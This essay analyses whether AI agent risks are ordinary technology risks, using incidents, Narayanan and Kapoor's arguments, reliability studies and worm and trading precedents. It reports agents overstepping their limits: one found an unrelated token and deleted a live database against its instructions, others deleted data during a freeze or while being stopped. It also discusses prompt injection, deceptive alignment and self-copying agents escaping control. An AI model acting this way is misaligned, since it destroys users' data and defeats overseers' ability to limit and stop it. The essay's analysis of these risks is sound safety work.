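# The argument that agentic AI risks are ordinary technology risks at larger scale

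## What the argument claims

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, without a person approving each step. Companies and private users have given agents access to code, email, databases and cloud accounts, and some agents have done damage with that access. Researchers disagree about what sort of danger this is. Some hold that engineers and regulators already know this danger from ordinary software and badly run institutions, and that agents only enlarge it because they work unsupervised, work fast and may come to copy themselves between machines. On this ordinary-risk view, safety engineering (designing technical systems and organisations so that faults do not become accidents) can grow to deal with agents. The best-known statement of the outlook behind it is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan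 and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

The threshold view is that agents beyond some level of capability create dangers that methods built for earlier technology do not address. People who hold this view can accept that most agent failures so far are ordinary, because they worry about agents that can evade supervision by people and programs.

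### One deletion, two descriptions

Both sides can cite an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to handle reservations and payments. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it encountered a credential that did not match. Jer Crane, the company's founder, recounted in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then searched for an access token (a string of characters that works like a password for programs), found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's data. This erased the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

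Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. On the Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Railway also kept separate backups offsite, and its staff restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

On the ordinary-risk view, this is a failure of access management. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's own account, and little in it would have puzzled an engineer fifteen years ago. Railway's API, which lets programs send it commands, accepted the agent's request just as it would have accepted one from an automated script. The token carried the widest access Railway offers, although Crane's company had created it only to manage web domains. Customers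 who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while the older API route deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and said it would make the reach of each token clearer. Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about whether customers could have had a narrower token, a kind of dispute much older than AI agents. Crane wrote that Railway did not offer one, while Abdelwahab wrote that it did but that the sign-up steps steered people past it.

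Someone who holds the threshold view would point first to the agent's behavior. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or look for credentials. When it met an obstacle, it went outside its task to find a way to remove it, and it violated written instructions that forbade destructive commands. Abdelwahab grants part of this, writing that agents move faster than human customers and that their actions are less closely tied to what someone asks of them. A delay and a token with narrower permissions would have stopped this agent. The threshold question is whether they would stop a much more capable agent that behaved the same way.

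Crane also published the agent's explanation, which included a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This explanation is weak evidence for either description because the language model generated it afterwards, in reply to a question, and it may not match what caused the action.

### Autonomy, speed and self-propagation

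A language model alone only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a scaffold as the layer of code, prompts and tools that lets a model act autonomously. Their example is Claude Code, which turns Anthropic's Claude models into coding agents. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the situation. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and sends back the result, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops the process. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on the tools and credentials in the scaffold as well as on the model.

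Autonomy is the degree to which an agent chooses and carries out its steps without a person's approval. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a Replit coding agent that did not need his approval at any step. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

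Speed matters when an agent acts faster than people can notice and respond. In the nine seconds the PocketOS incident took, for example, an engineer watching the screen would hardly have had time to read the command, let alone look up what the volume contained.

Self-propagation is a program's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep running there. An agent that copied its model files and scaffold to a rented server, and started a second agent there, would have propagated itself. This differs from an attacker spreading an agent, as happened in an attack on the coding assistant Cline described by Krebs on Security (2026). The attack began with a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text so that an AI system reading it will follow them. It left OpenClaw, an agent that users run on their own computers, installed with full system access on thousands of machines without their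 owners' consent. Human attackers started the process, and OpenClaw did not copy itself. Copying only the scaffold would be a weaker form of self-propagation, because a scaffold that calls a model on the developer's servers stops working once the developer cuts off its account.

### Three claims inside one argument

The ordinary-risk view contains three claims, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

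- The kind claim: the failures of AI agents are familiar from earlier technology and institutions.
- The means claim: engineers can extend known methods to contain those failures.
- The uptake claim: companies and governments will apply the methods in time.

The argument could be right that agentic AI risks are of a familiar kind but wrong that familiar remedies can handle them. Prompt injection, for example, resembles the older SQL injection attack, in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model takes in both as a single stream of text, so this remedy does not transfer directly.

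Likewise, the means claim can be true while the uptake claim is false, and PocketOS is a nearly pure example. Delayed deletion, narrow access rights and backups stored elsewhere are standard practice. Railway had already built delayed deletion into its dashboard, but added it to the route the agent used only after the accident. By the time of the accident, the Replit deletion had been public for nine months. Seven months after PocketOS, in November 2026, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected all the variables stored on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. A few cases cannot establish how often companies neglect such safeguards, since nobody writes up the agents that stayed within their limits, but they do show that companies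 may leave a known remedy unused.

The argument is reassuring only if all three claims are true. Suppose a reader gives the kind claim a probability of 0.8, the means claim 0.8 if the kind claim is true, and the uptake claim 0.8 if both of the others are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The numbers are only an illustration, but a reader can find each claim convincing and still conclude that the chance of all three being true is close to even.

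The kind claim is the main support for the means claim. Nobody can yet test today's methods on agents that do not exist, so the main reason to expect those methods to keep working is that the new failures would resemble older ones. If the kind claim is false, the means claim needs some other support. It could still be true, because methods that worked and that everyone used would keep people safe even from a wholly new sort of failure.

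Different evidence also bears on each claim. Older accidents can inform the kind claim. The means claim depends on whether particular controls work against particular agents, and the uptake claim depends on how firms and regulators behave under commercial pressure. The PocketOS accident supports the kind claim and, because the offsite backups worked, modestly supports the means claim, but it counts against the uptake claim.

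### What "normal" means in "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement that AI is normal technology to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a later clarification, adds that it does not mean mundane or predictable either. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast their view with treating AI as something like a separate species, and they regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay excludes military AI, on the ground that classified capabilities and unusual dynamics call for a separate analysis, so it does not support claims about agents in weapons. In the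 essay, they describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and do not try to look beyond a world of advanced AI that is still short of superintelligence.

The essay is known largely for predicting that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. That prediction does little to support the ordinary-risk view. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They said their argument about misuse is separate and depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society can absorb harm.

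The essay makes all three claims: AI risks are continuous with those of earlier technologies, controls from other branches of engineering can be applied to AI, and market forces and regulation will bring those controls into use. The tone on the third claim has since become more demanding. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and write that institutions need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. That reads more like a condition than a forecast, and a person could fully agree with it while doubting that the controls will be adopted.

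### Misalignment, control and loss of control

Misalignment is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user with no ill-intentioned person directing it, which distinguishes it from misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also distinguishes it from accidents. A misaligned system works as someone designed or commanded it to, but the design or command failed to capture what that person meant. Narayanan and Kapoor classify an agent that "escapes" and copies itself as misaligned. For agents, misalignment is hard to separate from accidents. At PocketOS, the agent acted against its user's intent and nobody meant harm, but one could equally call the deletion a malfunction. Misalignment also doesn't require an AI system to have secret plans. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (August 2026), agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage"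 because a broad goal and real-world access are enough.

Control means restricting an AI system from outside, through access limits, monitoring and shutdown, whatever the system is disposed to do. A token that cannot delete databases is a control, but an instruction telling the agent never to delete them is not, because it works only if the agent follows it. Crane drew this lesson from the accident and called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Control also does not require a person to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that an extreme arrangement in which the human either approves actions without real scrutiny or loses out to a less careful competitor. They put more trust in auditing, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

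Loss of control has no settled definition, but in its plainest sense it means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. A small loss of control in this sense happened in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. Yue repeatedly tried to stop the agent remotely and eventually had to intervene physically, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents.

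Many writers reserve the phrase "loss of control" for far worse events. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews 130 works, draws 12 concrete scenarios from them and compares these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it begins). It then distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but falls below the US government's threshold for a national event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control ends in human extinction. The incidents involving Yue's emails and the PocketOS database would both be deviations.

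Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most authors on the subject never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which shifts attention from the machine to the people around it. By this definition, the car rental firms lost some control that Saturday morning, although no AI system gained any. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control in varying degrees to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

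These definitions differ so much that one researcher can call loss of control an everyday event and another can call it speculative even if they agree on all the facts. Supporters of both the ordinary-risk view and the threshold view accept that deviations already happen, so their dispute is about the bounded and strict degrees of loss of control.

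## The case that agentic risks are ordinary risks

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their Knight First Amendment Institute essay to state a worldview, and they did not try to answer every objection to it. The parts that bear on agents still form an argument. In terms close to their own, it runs:

1. What matters about an AI system is its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, and not its intelligence.
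2. AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but people can prevent capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.
3. AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, because few important tasks demand superhuman speed.
4. Engineers can control AI in many ways besides training it to behave well or having a person approve every action.
5. Organisations give a system consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work.
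6. Deception by AI systems is an engineering problem, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.
7. The main defences against both misuse and misalignment lie downstream of the model, in the systems that an attacker or a faulty agent would have to get through.
8. Catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, which calls for research and for resilience (society's ability to absorb and recover from harm) and not for drastic restrictions.

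Most of these steps support the means claim. The step about organisations is a prediction of how companies will behave, so it belongs partly to the uptake claim. The rest of the argument depends heavily on this step.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power to change the world around it. They give the example of modern humans, who differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The PocketOS accident shows the same distinction in an agent. The model was equally capable before and after it found the Railway token, but it needed the token to delete a company's live database.

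Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to loss of control into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems power, and that power then leads to loss of control. In their description, people who fear superintelligence expect a sufficiently capable system to acquire power whatever anyone does, so these people concentrate on alignment, which here means making sure that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as leaving safety decisions to the AI system while it runs, and they would rather keep the system from gaining power by limiting what it can access.

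Engineers already have methods for limiting the harm a system can do. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Designers can make actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can watch over more capable ones.

The argument's weak point is that a capable agent may be good at acquiring power. The PocketOS agent found its token by itself. Limits on access work only as well as people maintain them, and a more capable agent could exploit smaller lapses.

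Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the people maintaining those limits will have AI too. They don't think AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with its help. They grant that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's move, but they think most work doesn't reward fast calculation the way chess does. For the few real-world tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

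This is persuasive about tasks that need speed, but agents also act fast where nobody needs them to, as at PocketOS. Railway's 48-hour delay fits the reactor model because it is a narrow automatic safeguard that doesn't depend on quick human reactions. However, someone had to anticipate the command it delays. Reactor engineers can list most of the readings that indicate danger, but an agent that can run any command on a computer can do harm in many more ways than its owner is likely to list.

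### The deployment argument

In a famous thought experiment, an AI system called a "paperclip maximizer" has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It takes the goal literally, realises that power would help, and eventually turns the resources that people need to survive into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the story depends on dubious assumptions about how people deploy technology.

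In their account, an organisation first tries a system where mistakes do little harm. If the system does badly, the organisation shuts it down or redesigns it. If it does well, the organisation gives it somewhat more important work and watches again. A system that interprets commands over-literally or lacks common sense would therefore fail long before anyone let it make a consequential decision. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down. They consider this gradual testing a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

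Narayanan and Kapoor do single out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as especially prone to misalignment. Problems often arise when designers reward a single measure over a long period. One agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They expect agents of this sort to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings, and an ineffective agent would not be given more responsibility.

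This works only if early tasks expose the faults that would matter later. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case where that did not happen, although they use it to explain why safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appeared highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the tool had been drawing on diagnoses doctors had already made.

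The argument also depends on agents with low-stakes work having limited access. The PocketOS agent had the kind of low-stakes job that agents should be given first, and it still reached the live database. Railway then fixed the fault, much as the argument would lead us to expect, but only after the damage. Many technologies became safe through that kind of learning, and it is a reasonable way to deal with accidents that people can recover from, but the correction would come too late for a harm they could not recover from.

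A deceptive system is a harder case because it could pass every early stage. "Deceptive alignment" describes a system that seems aligned during evaluation or early use and turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They mean that developers can work on it during development and deployment, as with other faults. Testing for deception is already a standard part of safety evaluation. Advances in AI improve detection as well as deception, and developers have an advantage because they can examine the inside of their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause an accident.

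None of this shows that detection will keep ahead of deception. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the value of looking inside a model depends on its design and on how much people invest in interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. Deception also differs from most engineering problems because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, whereas a bridge is no stronger during an inspection. The deployment argument relies on good performance in minor work as evidence about major work, and that evidence is weakest when a model may be deceptive.

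### Defences outside the model

The case for defences outside the model begins with misuse. An attacker who wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password might have an AI model read social media profiles, pick out a target and write a personal email. Each task is harmless by itself. If a model receives only the request for a persuasive email, nothing in its input shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because that information exists only in the attacker's own program.

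Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will always be a brittle defence. A developer could give the model far more information about its users, but this would breach the principle of least privilege and create new opportunities to steal personal data. Better protections are those that already work against human fraudsters: email filters, browser warnings, operating system security and staff training. For biological weapons, they would put the checks on obtaining materials. They add that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, and cite Google's use of language models in its tools for testing open-source software.

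They then extend the conclusion to misalignment, arguing that hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity would also protect against a misaligned AI system. Much of this protection does apply, because a server secured against criminals is also harder for an AI agent to break into.

The reasoning about misuse applies less well to misalignment. Refusal training fails against misuse because the model lacks information about what its user intends. Misalignment is a different problem, so that failure is little evidence about whether alignment training can prevent it. External defences also work best against outsiders, and a company's own agent already has working credentials for its systems. For that situation, Narayanan and Kapoor propose the measures in their section on control, limiting agents' access and making their actions reversible, which somebody has to set up for each agent.

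### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They use two kinds of uncertainty to explain precisely what they mean by "speculative", and they do not mean that the risk is unlikely or silly.

A speculative risk is one where people do not know whether the true risk is zero and where research could tell them. Asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Unless someone intervened, the true odds were either 0% or 100%, depending on the asteroid's course. The 2% reflected epistemic uncertainty, which came from the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements resolved it. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk by this definition. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly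 describing stochastic uncertainty, which comes from events that have not happened yet, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor base policy advice on this definition. They argue that if the danger might turn out to be zero, governments should work to find out whether it is, and should be wary of restrictions that would do harm if AI proves to be a normal technology. Their main example of such harm is concentrating AI in a few hands.

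The asteroid comparison is imperfect, though. YR4 kept to one orbit while astronomers measured it, but developers replace their models every few months, so a reassuring finding about one model may not hold for the next. Whether anyone builds a dangerously misaligned system also depends partly on decisions companies have not made yet, which is the kind of uncertainty Narayanan and Kapoor associate with nuclear war. And a speculative risk can still deserve urgent attention; astronomers did not ignore YR4, for example, while its risk was unresolved.

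### An agent that escapes and copies itself

Narayanan and Kapoor name three ways their optimism about accidents could prove wrong. Competition could push companies to take risks. A single company could become so large that its mistakes do damage everywhere, for example if one agent controlled almost all consumer devices and destroyed the data on them. Or a relatively inconspicuous company could lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself.

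They defer the case of the escaping agent to their discussion of misalignment, which covers deception, badly chosen objectives and commands taken too literally, but does not return to copying. Their general answer to misalignment therefore has to cover that case, and some parts of it fit better than others.

The deployment argument helps least with an escaping agent, because it is about how organisations decide what to entrust to a system, and an escaping agent takes access that nobody entrusted to it. This could happen even at a small firm that had given the agent only trivial work. Shutdown, the penalty in the paperclip errand, is also much less effective if a second copy is running on a machine that the firm does not control.

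Outside defences help more, because a copy needs a computer powerful enough to run the model and a way to pay for that computer or break into it. Cloud companies, banks and security teams already guard computers and payments against human criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor describe financial controls and safety regulations as layers of protection, and these would still be in place after an escape. The developer would also keep some of the advantage of being able to look inside the model, since it could still study the original even if it could not reach the copy.

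So the general answer covers an escaped agent if defences across the internet can stop an intruder of that agent's ability. That condition is hard to meet, because the agent could choose the worst-guarded machine it can find. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives reasons to think AI will help defenders, but no evidence that it will help them enough to meet this condition. The means claim rests here on an analogy with human attackers, and it is weaker than it is for a deleted database.

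### How reliable agents are

After the essay appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan helped to measure one of the things its deployment argument depends on, which is whether agents behave reliably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They divided it into four dimensions:

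- Consistency: whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how badly.

Twelve metrics cover these dimensions. One of them, outcome consistency, measures how uniform an agent's results are across repeated attempts at a task, rather than how often it succeeds. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five times. With four successes the score is 0.36, and with three it is 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

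Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also rewrote the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, altered data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

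The 15 models came from three companies, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026:

| Company | Newest model tested | Earlier models tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 (in two settings), o1, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku |

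Over that period accuracy rose steadily, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 at telling its own successes from its failures, where guessing would score 0.5, so it cannot be relied on to ask for help at the right moment.

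Kahn (2026) reported in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. He gave the one-seventh figure for customer service, but it appears to belong to GAIA, where Rabanser and colleagues found the least progress. "Several times more slowly" is therefore fair for open-ended tasks but exaggerated for structured ones.

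Those ratios also come from an early version of the study, which wrongly gave a consistency score of zero to every task on which an agent's five results were not all the same. The researchers also found that agents had been looking up GAIA's answers online. They have since corrected the formula, blocked the leaks and added newer models, and the Princeton University tracker still shows the same general trend. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and all three companies have since released newer generations, so the finding applies to models that are no longer the best available.

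The overall score should also be read with caution because robustness makes up a third of it, and even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 on robustness, leaving little room to improve. Between the least and most accurate agents, predictability nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.81, while consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.77. Progress was therefore slow mainly in certain abilities. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also note that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

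*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to faster improvement. On every benchmark in that study except HealthBench, a medical one, newer models succeeded more often when they repeated tasks within their reach. In hacking exercises, advanced mathematics and command-line work, the gains were largest on the harder tasks. The two studies can both be right, because a model that goes from failing a task every time to passing it three times in five has become more successful and less consistent. But the second study makes it harder to assume that unreliability will hold agents back for long, particularly in hacking.

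The reliability findings are some of the best support for the claim that agentic risks are the same in kind as ordinary technology risks. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues wrote that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat" in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST. An airline agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two does harm through inconsistency, a familiar problem in quality control.

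The findings support the deployment argument less well. The same Princeton University submission estimates that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and describes every current agent as far from that. If organisations held to such a standard, agents would stay out of the most dangerous jobs for some time. But the researchers recommended reliability thresholds to NIST, which suggests they do not expect companies to adopt them unprompted. The Replit deletion, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, happened after someone had connected an unreliable agent to a live database.

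Reliability is also a different property from alignment. Rabanser and colleagues left adversarial attacks and alignment out of their tests, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. An unreliable agent can still be harmful. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row is about 8%, which is far too low for handling refunds. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is about 99%, and one success is enough if the task is copying itself to another machine. The risk then depends on whether monitoring catches a failed attempt before the agent tries again.

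## Worms, trading failures and faulty updates as precedents

Long before anyone built an AI agent, programs spread from machine to machine by themselves, and trading systems lost money faster than people could switch them off. If the kind claim is right, the dangers of agents should be recognisable in such accidents, and five of them cover most of what worries people about agents. The Morris worm in 1988 and the SQL Slammer worm in 2003 copied themselves across the internet. Automated trading went badly wrong in the flash crash of 2010 and at the brokerage firm Knight Capital in 2012. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

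### Two worms

A worm is a program that copies itself over a network without anyone having to open a file. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on November 2, 1988, to show how weak network security was. It got into other machines by exploiting flaws in common programs, using settings that let some computers log in to others without a password, and guessing passwords.

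Morris did not want the worm to attract attention, so he had it check whether a machine already held a copy before installing another. Administrators could have defeated the worm by setting their machines to always report a copy, so he had it install itself one time in seven even when a copy was reported. He expected few copies to build up, because shutting down a computer removed the worm and most computers were shut down every week or two. But the worm checked machines far more often than he had guessed, and many were soon running so many copies that they crashed or froze. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was clogged and the instructions arrived too late.

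The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, though nobody counted them. Administrators needed several days to remove it. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Within weeks of the attack, the US Defense Department's research agency set up an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the defence against later attacks.

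Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, spread far faster. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its course from traffic reaching networks they monitored. The worm was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. Each infected machine sent that packet to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.

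Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded networks, and airlines cancelled flights. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) also lists failures of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and of part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's packets. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms have to be automatic.

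### Copying against removal

In its first minute, the Slammer worm doubled the number of machines it had infected about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, growing from one machine to 75,000 takes just over 16 doublings, or about 138 seconds.

The real worm took about four times as long to infect most of its targets. After roughly three minutes it was sending 55 million packets a second across the internet, and its growth slowed. This happened because more and more packets were going to machines that were already infected or immune and the copies were competing for bandwidth, not because of anything human defenders did.

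A simple rule describes the early growth of anything that copies itself. Let *N* be the number of copies running, *b* the rate at which each copy makes new ones, and *r* the rate at which copies disappear because someone removes them or their machine shuts down. Then

dN/dt = (b − r)N

If both rates stay constant, a population that starts at N₀ reaches N₀e^((b − r)t) after time *t*. When *b* is larger than *r*, it doubles every ln 2/(b − r). Hardly anyone was removing Slammer in its first minute, so *r* was close to zero and *b* was about 0.08 per second, or one new infection per infected machine about every 12 seconds.

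What decides the outcome is whether *b* − *r* is above or below zero. Suppose 1,000 copies of some program are running, and compare three cases:

| New copies per copy per day (*b*) | Removal rate per day (*r*) | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.05 | about 50 |
| 1.10 | 1.05 | about 20,000 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | about 20,000 |

A program that is dying out can become an epidemic if its copying rate rises by a tenth, or its removal rate falls by about as much, even though it is still the same kind of program. This matters for the step from the kind claim to the means claim, because a clean-up effort that worked against every earlier program could fail against one that is only slightly better at copying itself. Equally, a small improvement in removal can end an outbreak.

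Morris set both rates without knowing their values. The one-in-seven rule raised *b*, the weekly or fortnightly shutdowns determined *r*, and he misjudged the balance between them. Although he understood every line of his program, he could not predict what it would do on a network of thousands of machines.

### Trading at machine speed

The flash crash began at 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, and lasted about 36 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied it in *The Flash Crash* using records of individual trades in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A mutual fund group had started an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level,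 so a program tied to volume would sell faster as the market became more disorderly.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes before an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, though individual stocks took longer. Buyers and sellers made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably do little lasting harm to the way markets allocate resources.

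Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. The selling program followed its owners' instructions. The damage came from programs reacting to one another. According to normal accident theory, associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, such failures are unavoidable in complex, tightly linked systems.

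Regulators responded by extending the automatic pause. Five weeks after the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) approved rules to halt trading in certain stocks if the price moved 10% or more within five minutes. In May 2012 it approved a plan to prevent trades during rapid price swings, along with revised market-wide pauses (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*). These remedies suit a market because its trades pass through a small number of exchanges, each of which can stop them, whereas AI agents work across the internet, where nobody has a comparable way to halt activity.

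Knight Capital's accident on August 1, 2012, began with ordinary carelessness. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces it to code that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the part of this code that counted filled shares and did not retest the rest. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When the market opened, that setting switched on the old code on the eighth server, which began sending orders without registering that they had already been filled.

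Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. In one attempt to fix the problem while the system was still trading, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers as well.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading, and the firm had fixed only that fault. A US rule already required brokers to have automatic limits on erroneous orders, and Knight's chief executive had signed a flawed certificate under it five months before the accident. The SEC (2013)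 fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

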